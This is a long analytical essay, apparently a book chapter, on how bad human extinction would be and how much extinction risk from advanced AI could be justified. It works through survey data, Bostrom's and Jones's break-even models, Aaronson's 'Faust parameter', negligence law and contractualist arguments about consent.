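Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's guess about most people's views. They asked participants to rank three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. They used 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery more plausible. Participants who ranked the outcomes in that order then said which difference in badness was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% or the one between 80% and 100%. The researchers counted those who chose the second difference as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

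The researchers randomly assigned other participants to different versions of the question. In one, the catastrophe killed zebras, and in another it left people unable to have children. A third included a reminder to consider the long-term consequences, and in a fourth, participants read that humanity, if it survived, would enjoy a very long future without war, crime or depression. The table shows what percentage of those who gave the expected ranking in each group found extinction uniquely bad.

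| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original question | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked | not asked |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | not asked | not asked |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | not asked | not asked |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The samples contained 1,251, 855, 196 and 71 people respectively. Parfit's guess held in all three groups of laypeople. The American and student samples repeated the British results, except that sterilisation made no statistically significant difference in the United States.

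Schubert and colleagues conclude that people concentrate on the immediate victims and neglect the long term. The reminder supports this, but it also gave participants a clue to the answer the researchers had in mind. The most favourable version told participants that the future would be wonderful, which is something people might doubt. An earlier survey of 183 Americans by the same team suggests that many people are also undecided about the underlying ethics. Asked whether the world gets better if a happy person comes into existence, they gave an average answer of 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to the midpoint.

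No independent team seems to have repeated the comparison. In the closest later study, *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), researchers again including Caviola asked different questions. Between 66% and 70% of participants in two American samples and one Chinese sample considered extinction within a century bad, while 7% to 9% considered it good. When asked how likely extinction would have to be for its prevention to become society's highest priority, participants gave a median answer of 30% in the United States and 40% in China.

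Those figures are an unstable measure of how bad people think extinction would be. In another experiment with 1,000 Americans, the median fell from 20% to 9.5% when participants first considered a threat to a city of a million people. However, their preferences between preventing extinction and spending on services such as healthcare and education did not change.

### When future people decide the matter

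The next table compares the harm to people now alive with the loss of future lives, using the upper end of Geruso and Spears's projection and Bostrom's figure for the Earth.

| Chance of extinction | Expected deaths of people now alive | Expected future lives lost, out of 30 billion | Expected future lives lost, out of 10¹⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 80 million | 300 million | 100 trillion |
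| 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | 30,000 | 10 billion |
| 1 in 1 trillion | 0.008 | 0.03 | 10,000 |

A 1% risk of extinction means 80 million expected deaths among people now alive. A risk of that size or more is extremely grave even if future people count for nothing, and no ordinary product or profit could justify it. Future people would affect the verdict only if the promised benefit to people now alive were on the same scale, as Bostrom supposes in his 2026 calculation about superintelligence.

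In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley make a similar argument about public spending. Drawing on published estimates, they put the average American's chance of dying in a nuclear war, engineered pandemic or AI disaster in the next decade at about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. They argue that governments should therefore do much more to prevent such disasters "even if future generations do not matter at all". They also warn that treating the loss of future generations as overwhelmingly bad could require people today to make extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, which voters would not accept.

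At a risk of one in a trillion, the case against the gamble depends almost entirely on future people, and on there being a great many of them. Even 30 billion future lives add only 0.03 lives to the expected loss. Someone who accepts Thorstad's lower estimates can therefore care about future generations as much as Bostrom does and still regard the risk as trivial.

### Could AI replace what is lost?

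Some people think humanity's extinction would matter much less if AI systems took its place. Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe is compatible with this view, because it refers to intelligent life that originated on Earth rather than to *Homo sapiens*. He argues that people might change themselves into a different species without anything bad having happened. But he doesn't assume that any intelligent successor would be an adequate replacement, since it might lack the qualities that make a future worth having.

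Some people think human extinction could be acceptable. *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026), a commentary opposed to replacing humanity, quotes the computer scientist Rich Sutton, who said of extinction caused by AI, "I think it would be OK" if humans were really holding the universe back. It also cites the researcher Andrew Critch's estimate, based on his impression rather than a survey, that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with extinction because they expect AI to be morally superior.

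The case for replacement is strongest for someone who wants the greatest total happiness and believes that AI systems will be conscious and happy, though nobody has established that they will be. It might also appeal to someone who cares mainly about science and art, if machines could carry them on. Successors would not make up for the deaths of people now alive. On the person-affecting view, they would not even count as a benefit to weigh against those deaths, because machines that never existed would have lost nothing.

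## How large a benefit could justify a chance of extinction?

If only people now alive count, the loss from extinction is the years they would otherwise have lived, about forty each on average. A technology that gave everyone many more years might then be worth some chance of killing everyone. In his 2026 paper on superintelligence, Bostrom calculates that even a very high chance could be worth accepting.

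### The break-even probability

Let *A* be people's remaining life expectancy without a technology, *B* their life expectancy with it if all goes well, and *p* the chance that it kills everyone at once. Refusing the technology gives each person *A* years on average. Proceeding gives (1 − *p*) × *B* years, since nobody lives any longer if it fails. Proceeding therefore raises life expectancy when

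(1 − *p*) × *B* > *A*, or *p* < 1 − *A*/*B*.

The quantity 1 − *A*/*B* is the break-even probability, the chance of catastrophe at which the expected gains equal the expected losses.

Bostrom takes *A* to be 40 years, because global life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median person is a little over 30. For *B*, he supposes that superintelligence would lead to medicine that keeps everyone as healthy as a twenty-year-old in a rich country. Such people have about a 0.07% chance of dying each year, and at that rate they would live another 1 ÷ 0.0007, or roughly 1,400, years on average. The break-even probability is then

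1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

Much smaller benefits can still justify a large risk. If the technology added only 20 years, so that *B* was 60, the break-even probability would be 33%. The next table gives the extra life expectancy that would offset each level of risk.

| Chance of killing everyone | Extra life expectancy needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 21 minutes |
| 1% | 5 months |
| 10% | 4.4 years |
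| 50% | 40 years |

Ending most disease would surely add more than five months to the average life. By this measure, that benefit would easily justify taking a 1% chance of killing everyone.

Individuals differ widely from the average. If the technology added 20 years to everybody's life, the break-even probability would be 71% (1 − 8/28) for a woman of eighty who expects to live another eight years, and 22% for a child who expects another seventy. Bostrom accepts that people who are old, ill or poor have more reason to want superintelligence early, and he thinks a policy that gave extra weight to the worst off would bring the date forward.

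### Surgery or roulette?

The formula also shows why Bostrom compares superintelligence to heart surgery instead of Russian roulette. Someone who plays Russian roulette gains nothing by surviving, so *B* equals *A* and the break-even probability is zero. The heart patient described earlier could expect to live half a year without the operation and twenty years if it succeeded, so the break-even probability is 1 − 0.5/20, or 97.5%, almost the same as Bostrom's figure for superintelligence.

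He is replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a worldwide ban on advanced AI. He writes that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", only later and of other causes. He adds that superintelligence might help prevent other dangers humanity faces, so refusing to build it is not safe either.

The comparison with surgery is weaker on timing. A patient with severe heart disease may have only months to live, whereas the average person has forty years left. Someone with that much time would usually postpone a dangerous operation if surgeons were getting better at it.

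### Launch now or later?

Bostrom's later models allow for waiting. In the simplest of them, everyone has a 2.5% chance of dying each year until launch, which gives an average of 40 years, and safety research cuts the risk of catastrophe by the same fraction *g* every year. Let *p*₀ be the risk today, *m*₀ and *m*₁ the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and *r* = −ln(1 − *g*). The delay that maximises life expectancy is

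*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

or zero if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. The table applies this formula to several cases.

| Risk today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | no delay | no delay | no delay |
| 5% | no delay | no delay | 7 months |
| 20% | no delay | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | no delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
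| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

Long delays make sense only when the initial risk is high and safety research is neither very fast nor almost useless. If research is slow, people die during the wait for little reduction in risk, while if it is fast, a short wait achieves most of what a long one would.

Bostrom then allows for the possibility that people care less about later years. If they discount each year by 3%, a life expectancy of 40 years is worth about 18 years of life in the present, and one of 1,400 years is worth only about 33. The break-even probability of extinction for launching now instead of never then falls from 97% to 44%. Life after a successful launch may also be better as well as longer. If it were twice as good, the 44% would rise to 72%. Bostrom finds that further improvements make less and less difference to the best launch date, because almost everything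 already depends on living to see a successful launch.

Finally, the thousandth extra year of life may matter less to people than the tenth. To account for this, Bostrom uses a figure from health economics and assumes that the value of a life rises with its length to the power of 0.74. This change alone lowers the highest justifiable chance of extinction only from 97% to about 93%.

His more detailed models separate the time before anyone can build such a system from the time between building and deploying it. He assumes that safety research will go fastest in the first weeks or months after the system is built, since researchers can then study it directly and use it to help them. Progress would be slower over the next year and much slower after that. In these models, the best plan is often to pause for a few months or years before deployment, and in many cases to build the system sooner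 than would otherwise happen. He summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The advice depends heavily on the early burst of safety progress, which nobody has yet observed.

In another version, nobody knows the system's risk, which could be anything from 1% to 99%. Researchers test the system repeatedly as they make it safer, and its chance of failing each test equals its risk at that moment. These tests can reveal a very dangerous system but can barely distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. The best policy is to launch fairly soon after a series of passes and to wait after failures. This policy helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on a bad result.

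Bostrom heads one of his tables "Acceptable AI-risk", but he does not claim to have shown that such risks are acceptable all things considered. He writes that the analysis "does not on its own imply" support for any policy. It sets aside future generations and treats the launch date as something one person could choose. He also lists ways a pause could backfire, such as development moving to less careful countries or into secret military programmes, or a temporary halt becoming permanent.

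Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls Bostrom's restriction to people now alive "a kind of deniability clause". He holds Bostrom responsible for publishing this part of the analysis first and leaving future generations for later, and he fears that policymakers will take it literally. He notes that in some cases the models favour launching immediately even at a 95% risk. This follows from the break-even formula, since waiting has no benefit if safety research achieves nothing, and 95% is below the break-even risk of 97%.

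### What a ten-year delay would cost

Suppose launching now has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and ten years of safety research would cut this to 5%. Launching now gives a life expectancy of

0.90 × 1,400 = 1,260 years.

With Bostrom's death rate of 2.5% a year, about 22% of people die during the wait. Including the 8.8 years that people live on average in those ten years, waiting gives

8.8 + 0.779 × 0.95 × 1,400 ≈ 1,045 years.

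Launching now is better by more than 200 years. It would be better even if the delay removed the risk, because 22% of people would die waiting, compared with a 10% chance of death at launch.

But this death rate is much too high for the next ten years. A rate of 2.5% would mean 200 million deaths in the first year. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or 0.78% of the population. His model gives everyone the same chance of dying each year, but death rates are much higher among the old, and most people alive today are young enough to survive a ten-year delay.

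At the present rate, about 620 million people, or 7.75%, would die in ten years. Waiting then gives

9.6 + 0.9225 × 0.95 × 1,400 ≈ 1,237 years.

Launching now is still better, but by less than 2%. Waiting would be slightly better if ten years of research cut the risk to 3% instead of 5%, or if people discounted later years by 3%. The case for an immediate launch at a 10% risk therefore looks strong largely because of a simplification in the model.

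At these death rates, a one-year delay increases life expectancy only if it lowers the chance of extinction by about 0.7 percentage points. Someone facing a 10% risk might reasonably hope for a reduction that large. If the risk is 1%, a year of research would have to remove about 70% of it. So for people now alive, a delay is much easier to justify when the risk is high.

A ten-year delay would deny the benefit to the 620 million people who die during it. The survivors, and humanity as a whole, would still receive the benefit, but ten years late. Someone who also counts future generations would have a strong reason to wait, because halving the chance of extinction would protect far more lives than would be lost during the delay.

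Better medicine would also make waiting less harmful. Bostrom imagines that people become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years, even without superintelligence. A fifty-year delay might then make sense, since it would lead to no more deaths than a delay of less than ten years would today.

### How much risk is greater wealth worth?

Extra years of life are easy to compare with death, but extra income is not. The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, weighs the two with a standard formula for how much well-being, *u*, a person gets from consumption, *c*:

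*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*^(1−*γ*) ÷ (1 − *γ*), or *ū* + ln *c* if *γ* = 1.

The constant *ū* makes being alive better than being dead, which counts as zero. The number *γ* (gamma) measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When it is 1, the formula is logarithmic, and each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. When it is higher, well-being cannot rise above a fixed limit, however much consumption grows.

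In Jones's first model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a 1% chance of extinction. By the model, people should keep using AI until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption (10% ÷ 1% = 10). In the United States the ratio is now about 6, since economists typically value a year of life at $250,000 and average consumption is around $40,000.

With logarithmic utility, ln *c* must rise by 4 to bring the ratio from 6 to 10, so consumption must grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, which takes forty years. Humanity's chance of surviving those forty years is e^(−0.4), or 67%, so people should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer.

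If *γ* is 2, the ratio reaches 10 once consumption has risen by only 57%, which takes four and a half years and brings a total risk of 4%. If *γ* is 3, the total risk is 2%. In slides from November, Jones (2025) explains that people do not need a fourth flat-screen television and would prefer more years to enjoy what they have. He also wonders whether entrepreneurs are less risk-averse than other people.

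The result is also very sensitive to the yearly risk. If the risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, the target ratio is 5, already below 6, so people should not use the AI at all, even with logarithmic utility. Jones calls both percentages "completely made up".

His second model has a one-time risk of extinction when people adopt the AI. The table shows the highest risk worth taking under different assumptions about what the AI achieves.

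| Value of *γ* | 10% yearly growth | Unlimited consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (nearly logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The figure for unlimited consumption is only 7.1% because well-being has a maximum when *γ* is 2. In Jones's figures, present well-being is 6 and the maximum is 7, so even infinite wealth would add only one-seventh of the maximum. Ordinary growth of 2% a year would bring half of that gain anyway, once later years are discounted. The benefit that only AI can provide is therefore one-fourteenth of the maximum, or 7.1%.

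Longer life is different because the gain and the possible loss are both measured in years of life. Halving the death rate in Jones's model doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Without discounting, the break-even probability is 1 − 100/200, or 50%, as in Bostrom's formula. Jones discounts later years at an effective rate of 1%, so the two lifespans are worth 50 and about 67 years. Longer life alone then justifies a risk of up to 25%, which accounts for most of the 29% and 26.5% in the table.

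A 1% risk is below every figure in the table. It exceeds the limit in only one of the cases Jones reports. In that case the limit is 0.9%, *γ* is 3, people give more weight to the future, and AI brings unlimited consumption but no extra years of life.

All these limits assume that a 10% chance of extinction is no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people disagree and that their view could lead to lower limits. He also leaves out the possibility of waiting for the risk to fall. Tom Houlden added pauses to the model in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024). After correcting an error in the code in August 2025, he found that a pause was best under some assumptions.

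### Paying to reduce the risk

A risk below the break-even probability may still be unjustifiable if someone could have reduced it with a reasonable sacrifice. The Colorado court applied similar reasoning to Nathan Hall, who could have enjoyed skiing without going so dangerously fast.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) estimates how much spending to reduce the risk would be reasonable. American government agencies value a life at around $10 million when they set safety rules. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is therefore worth 0.01 × $10 million = $100,000 to each person, more than the country's annual output per person. For comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's output during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the mortality risk was about 0.3%.

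How much to spend on reducing the risk depends on what the money can achieve. In Jones's main example, the risk is 1% over ten years, research could remove at most half of it, and spending a whole year's national output would achieve half of that reduction. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year, which cuts the risk to 0.67%. Jones also ran ten million simulations with different assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output, although in a third of the simulations it was zero because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. These figures exclude benefits to future generations.

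Stanford GSB (2026) quotes Jones as saying that the right amount to spend is "way bigger than anything we're spending now", and puts his minimum at over $310 billion a year for the United States. If he is even roughly right, someone who takes a 1% risk with few precautions would have to explain why they did not build the technology more safely, as well as point to its benefits.

### Aaronson's 2%

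Some people state how much risk they would take. Aaronson gave his limit as 2% in *Should GPT exist?*, a blog post he wrote in February 2023 while working on AI safety at OpenAI. He defined the "Faust parameter" as the highest chance of existential catastrophe a person would accept for everyone to learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions, such as what the true quantum theory of gravity is and what came before the Big Bang.

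A 2% chance of killing everyone alive amounts to 160 million expected deaths, which is a lot to risk for knowledge. Aaronson's definition doesn't mention curing any disease. It is also narrower than a limit on AI development, though people often read it as one.

In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, written the following month, Aaronson explained that he had meant 2% as the risk he would tolerate, not as a forecast. He then forecast a chance of around 2% that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction, and about the same or a higher chance that it would play a central part in saving humanity. On balance he favoured continuing "with extreme caution".

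This second argument is stronger, because it weighs one risk to survival against another. Suppose there is a 10% chance that something else will destroy humanity this century, and AI would reduce it to 5%. Humanity's chance of surviving is 90% without AI and (1 − *p*) × 95% with it, so AI improves the odds if *p* is below 1 − 90/95, or about 5.3%. Even someone who cares only about the long-term future could accept a risk on these grounds. With Aaronson's own figures, though, the effects on survival might roughly cancel out, and the decision would then depend on AI's other benefits.

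Häggström declines to give his own Faust parameter, saying only that it is far above 10⁻³⁰ and far below the present risk from AI, which he puts well above 10%. That risk would also exceed Aaronson's limit, so the two disagree mainly about how dangerous AI is.

The blogger Scott Alexander replied to Aaronson in *Kelly Bets On Civilization* (2023). He imagines a gambler who has a 75% chance of winning each double-or-nothing bet. Betting everything each time gives the highest average winnings, but the gambler has a 76% chance of having nothing left after five bets. Under the Kelly criterion, the gambler would instead bet half the money each time. Alexander concludes that people should bet freely on most technologies, since society can recover from a failure, but should be much more cautious about any that could destroy the world.

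Taken literally, the Kelly criterion would forbid any chance of losing everything, however small. The rule maximises the average logarithm of a gambler's wealth, and the logarithm approaches minus infinity as wealth approaches zero. Jones also uses logarithms but allows a one-in-three chance of extinction, because he gives death a value of zero. Alexander doesn't take the rule literally. He accepts that every technology has some minute chance of ending the world, and he would find it depressing if nobody ever built AI. His argument supports delaying AI more than it supports never building it, since people who wait can still take the gamble later at better odds.

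### Benefits that may never arrive

In the original 1% case, success brings an enormous good for certain. Real technologies may kill nobody and still fail to deliver what their developers promised. Let *s* be the chance that longer lives follow if the technology does not kill everyone, and suppose that otherwise life expectancy stays at *A*. The break-even probability becomes

1 − *A* ÷ [*sB* + (1 − *s*)*A*].

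| Chance that longer lives follow | Break-even if they last 1,400 years | Break-even if they last 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97% | 33% |
| 10% | 77% | 4.8% |
| 1% | 25% | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 3.3% | 0.05% |

When the benefit is more modest, the chance of success is crucial. A 1% risk of extinction is worth taking for an extra 20 years of life only if the chance of getting them is at least 2%. But if people might live for 1,400 years, even a one-in-a-thousand chance is more than enough. Anyone who distrusted the devil's trades should also distrust this result, because it depends almost entirely on a remote possibility of extremely long life. The calculation also omits futures in which people survive but are worse off than before. Including them would lower every figure in the table.

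The dangers may also arrive before the benefits. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, compares production to a chain with many links. Growth cannot accelerate greatly until machines can do nearly all the tasks, because the tasks left to humans slow the rest. But breaking a single link can do great damage. Someone could use an AI that is superhuman only at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory, long before AI had transformed medicine.

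### Would people accept the trade?

The break-even formula gives every year of life equal value, whether it is a person's next or their thousandth. It implies that a person should be indifferent between taking and refusing a coin toss that either doubles their remaining life or kills them immediately, and should take it if winning adds one more year on top of the doubling. Bostrom himself thinks few people would. His adjustment for the declining value of extra years lowers the break-even probability of death for doubling one's remaining life from 50% to 40%, which is probably still more than most people would risk.

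Häggström doubts that ordinary people would accept anything like the risks in Bostrom's models. He suspects that most would reject the question if asked whether they would take a 95%, 20% or even 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in order to live to 1,000. This is a guess, and people sometimes change their minds when they fall ill and actually face the choice. But they also want their children to be safe and humanity to continue. Bostrom argues that concern for relatives roughly cancels out, because the young and the old care about each other. He counts only relatives who are already alive, so his calculation leaves out the wish to have descendants.

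On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, dying before about seventy is a misfortune, but living far beyond it adds little. If so, the prospect of much longer lives would justify much less risk, and the young would have the most to lose from an early launch. Bostrom thinks this view confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged eighty and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

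That study is good evidence that old people want to go on living, but it fits poorly with his assumption that life after superintelligence might be twice as good. For patients who would give up no more than one month in twelve in exchange for good health, a healthy month is worth at most 12/11 of a month in their present condition, a gain of about 9%.

These doubts weaken the case for accepting a 30% or 90% risk much more than the case for accepting a 1% risk. Many patients would take a 1% chance of dying in an operation that could give them another twenty healthy years. But these patients choose the risk for themselves, and their families live on if they die.

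## Is weighing total benefits against total harms the right test?

Bostrom and Jones both compare people's expected gains with their expected losses. But with a technology that might kill everyone, a few people decide, everyone bears the risk, and some may gain far more than others. Many lawyers and philosophers think this can make a risk unjustifiable even when the total benefits exceed the total harms.

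### The Learned Hand formula

The best-known legal test of this kind comes from tort law, the civil law of injuries. In *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor, Judge Learned Hand proposed a formula for negligence. If *B* is the burden of a precaution, *P* the probability of an injury without it and *L* the size of the loss, the precaution is due when

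*B* < *P* × *L*.

The burden of a precaution (*B*) includes any benefits lost by taking it, as Simons (2008) explains in *Tort Negligence, Cost-Benefit Analysis, and Tradeoffs*. If the only way to avoid a danger is not to build a technology, *B* is all the good the technology would have done.

A General Motors memo discussed in Viscusi (2015), *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, shows how much the test's result depends on the value placed on a life. Moving a car's fuel tank would have cost $8.59 per car and, on Viscusi's figures, prevented 55 deaths for every five million cars. The company valued each death at $200,000, so *P* × *L* was only $2.20 per car and the test did not require it to move the tank. Viscusi objects that companies took such values from court awards, when they should have asked how much money people want for running small risks. If 10,000 workers each accept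 $910 for a one-in-10,000 chance of death, they receive $9.1 million in total for one expected death. At $7 million per life, which he considers the right value at the time of the trial over the tank, *P* × *L* is $77 per car, well above the $8.59 cost, so the company should have moved the tank.

There is a good argument for reading "unjustifiable" in the same way. The Model Penal Code uses that word for both negligence and recklessness, so if a risk is worth taking, being aware of it can't make it reckless. People also accept trading some lives for lesser goods. Simons cites the philosopher Alastair Norcross, who points out that most people see no duty to impose a national speed limit of 50 miles an hour, although it would save lives and driving faster may give people only convenience.

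### Weighing without adding everything up

Other cases make adding up benefits and harms look wrong. In an example that the legal scholar Gregory Keating adapted from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, equipment has crushed a technician during a World Cup broadcast. Rescuers can save him only by interrupting the match for thirty minutes, which would disappoint a billion viewers. If small pleasures add up without limit, the pleasure of enough viewers would outweigh his life. Posner has also conceded that under his version of the test, which measures losses in money, people should feel free to drive faster in poor neighbourhoods, where victims earn less.

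Simons does not conclude that weighing is a mistake. In his review of Alexander and Ferzan's book, Simons writes that courts should balance risks against reasons, but that the balance should not aim simply to maximise welfare. They might ignore benefits that are trivial to each person, or rank bodily safety above money. They might also put a thumb on the scale by requiring a precaution when

*B* < *n* × *P* × *L*,

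where *n* is greater than 1. If the expected loss is $50 and *n* is 2, an $80 precaution is due even though it fails Hand's test. Simons asks why anyone should choose one value of *n* over another, and whether it would be better to give safety its proper weight from the start.

*Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town?* (Keating, 2018) compares Hand's approach with two stricter standards, one requiring every feasible precaution and the other requiring precautions until the activity is safe. Simons finds a stricter rule most plausible where one side gets all the benefit. The owners of a sports ground might owe more protection to passers-by than to spectators, who enjoy the game. *The Domain of Torts* goes further, arguing that American courts already ignore the size of a purely private benefit when someone imposes a one-sided risk to get it.

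### A 2% chance of death for everyone

Suppose a policy gives everyone alive a 2% chance of immediate death and the survivors 20 extra years of life. The average person would otherwise live another 40 years. In Hand's terms, the burden of refusing is 0.98 × 20 = 19.6 years per person, and the expected loss from going ahead is 0.02 × 40 = 0.8 years. The policy passes easily and would fail only if *n* exceeded 24.5.

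The policy might be a medical treatment that kills 2% of the people who receive it, in which case about 160 million people will almost certainly die. Or it might be a technology with a 2% chance of killing everyone and a 98% chance of killing nobody. The expected number of deaths is the same in both cases.

### A right not to be put at risk

Some philosophers think people have rights that others may not violate merely to produce a greater total benefit. Robert Nozick saw that risk is a problem for this view, because it is unclear how large a chance of killing someone violates their right not to be killed. If any chance does, almost everything is forbidden. In Judith Jarvis Thomson's example, someone who lights a gas stove exposes the neighbours to a minute risk of an explosion. A right this strict would rule out lighting the stove as well as the 2% policy. If the right covers only large risks,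 it needs a cut-off, which would be as arbitrary as the legal minimum discussed earlier.

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposes a right not to be exposed to risk, which can be overridden if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to people's advantage. Driving can qualify, because most people who face danger from traffic also benefit from it. The 2% policy might qualify too, since everyone faces the same risk for the same reward.

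It would not qualify if the rewards were very unequal. Suppose a tenth of the population got 200 extra years each and the rest got none. The average gain would still be 20 years, so the total would be unchanged, but nine people in ten would give up 0.8 years of expected life and gain nothing.

John Oberdiek explains why imposing a risk can be wrong even if no harm follows. He compares it to laying a trap on someone's path. She may never step in it, but she has one fewer safe route, and having safe options is part of controlling one's own life. Under the 2% policy nobody would have a safe option, so even the survivors could complain if nobody could justify the policy to them. The argument is less convincing for someone who never learns of the risk and would have done the same things without it. It also leaves open how good a justification has to be, a question Oberdiek uses contractualism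 to answer.

### What could each person reasonably reject?

According to Scanlon's contractualism, as Jussi Suikkanen summarises it, an action is right if we can justify it to others on grounds they could not reasonably reject. Each person's objection is considered separately, so a billion viewers cannot combine their disappointment, and no single viewer's objection is as strong as the technician's.

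Johann Frick applies this test before anyone knows the outcome, an approach called ex ante contractualism. Each person compares their own prospects with and without the policy. The average person can expect 0.98 × 60 = 58.8 more years with the 2% policy and 40 without it. A child who would otherwise live another 70 years can expect 88.2 with the policy. If people care only about length of life, nobody has a strong objection. Each person bears the risk for their own possible gain, as in surgery, so the policy does not sacrifice one person for another's benefit.

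Judging the policy afterwards gives a different answer, at least for the medical treatment. Those who died lost about 40 years each, while each survivor gained 20, so the dead have the strongest objection. But this reasoning is too strict, because it would also count against any large vaccination programme or new road. Somebody will probably die as a result, and that person will have lost more than any one beneficiary gained.

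*Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) presents this as a dilemma. Contractualists can hardly justify the risks of most public policy if they consider actual outcomes, but if they consider only prospects, it is unclear how their advice differs from ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Suikkanen prefers a middle view that considers both the harms people suffer and the risks they live under.

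Judging a risk by each person's prospects differs from adding up total harms and benefits when risks are unequal. In one of Simons's examples, a regulator can clean up only one of two places. In Smallville, toxic chemicals give each of 1,000 residents a one-in-1,000 chance of death. In Big City, they give each of 100,000 residents a two-in-100,000 chance. Cleaning up Big City would save two lives on average and cleaning up Smallville only one, but each person in Smallville faces fifty times the risk. A regulator who compares individual objections would probably choose Smallville. This conflict doesn't arise when everyone faces the same risk for the same reward, so an equally shared risk of extinction is one of the cases where judging by individual prospects adds least to a calculation of totals.

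### When everyone dies together

Each person's prospects are the same under either 2% policy, the treatment or the technology. The treatment's risks are independent, so one person's death doesn't make anyone else's more likely, whereas the technology's are perfectly correlated, so either everyone dies or nobody does.

Someone who cared only about fairness between people might even prefer the technology, because nobody could profit from anyone else's death and there is a 98% chance that nobody would be harmed. With the treatment, survivors would gain from a policy that killed millions of others.

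But people usually care about more than their own survival. In a family of four, the treatment carries a nearly 8% chance of killing at least one member, but only a one-in-6.25-million chance of killing all four. The technology carries a 2% chance of killing the whole family. Some parents might prefer the technology's risk because no one in the family would be left to grieve, while others would most want at least one of their children to live. The treatment would also leave about 7.84 billion survivors, and if doctors introduced it gradually, they could stop after the first deaths.

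A test based on individuals' objections can include some of the loss of future generations if people may object on behalf of their children or because they want humanity to continue. But people who never exist cannot object, so anyone who thinks the loss of future generations matters has to count it separately.

### Could humanity consent?

Nobody can opt out of a risk of human extinction. Häggström is sympathetic to the view that imposing such a risk requires everyone's permission, but he doubts that the medical idea of informed consent can be extended that far. He cites Hansson's objection that anything short of a personal veto is not informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". But if everyone had a veto, projects that affect many people would be practically impossible, and Häggström thinks technological progress would stop.

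Simons makes a similar point about ordinary risks. Bystanders and children never agree to most of the dangers around them, so he asks whether they benefit enough from the activity that creates the danger, not whether they consented to it.

The objection that individual vetoes would stop most projects is weaker when the danger is extinction. Very few projects threaten everybody, and vetoes over only those projects would not have stopped railways or vaccines. But among eight billion people someone would always refuse, so the vetoes would amount to a ban. If a banned project could have cured fatal diseases, the people who died without the cure would not have consented to the ban either.

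Häggström's alternative is collective consent through democratic elections in which the risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In August 2025 he wrote that none of these conditions existed for AI. Elections would make the decision more legitimate than if a company made it, but they would not secure each person's consent, because a majority can outvote a frightened minority and voters in one country cannot consent for the rest of the world.

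### Juries and companies that priced lives

If weighing lives against benefits is sometimes right, it should be acceptable to do it openly. Viscusi's *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000) tested how people react when a company does this. In the experiment, 489 Americans eligible for jury service read about a car maker that could have prevented ten expected deaths by spending $40 million, or $400 per car, on a safer electrical system. It had not done so, and courts had awarded victims' families $800,000 in compensation. Participants said whether the company should also pay punitive damages, which are meant to punish and generally require recklessness or worse.

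Each participant read one version of the story. The last two rows of the table come from a follow-up study with another 206 people.

| What the company did | Favoured punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis of costs and benefits | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $800,000 | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $3 million, as the government then did | No fewer | $10 million |
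| An engineer's analysis, which the company ignored | 89% | $3 million |
| Analysis, with an explanation of how similar studies had improved safety | 76% | $1 million |

The median award was highest when the company used the government's figure. Viscusi suggests that participants treated the company's value for a life as a starting point and felt they had to exceed it. It is less clear whether the company's analysis changed how many people wanted to punish it. His 2000 abstract reports that analysis made punitive awards more frequent, but his 2015 account describes the frequency as unchanged or no lower. Only about a hundred people read each version in the sequel, so the fall to 76% may be partly chance.

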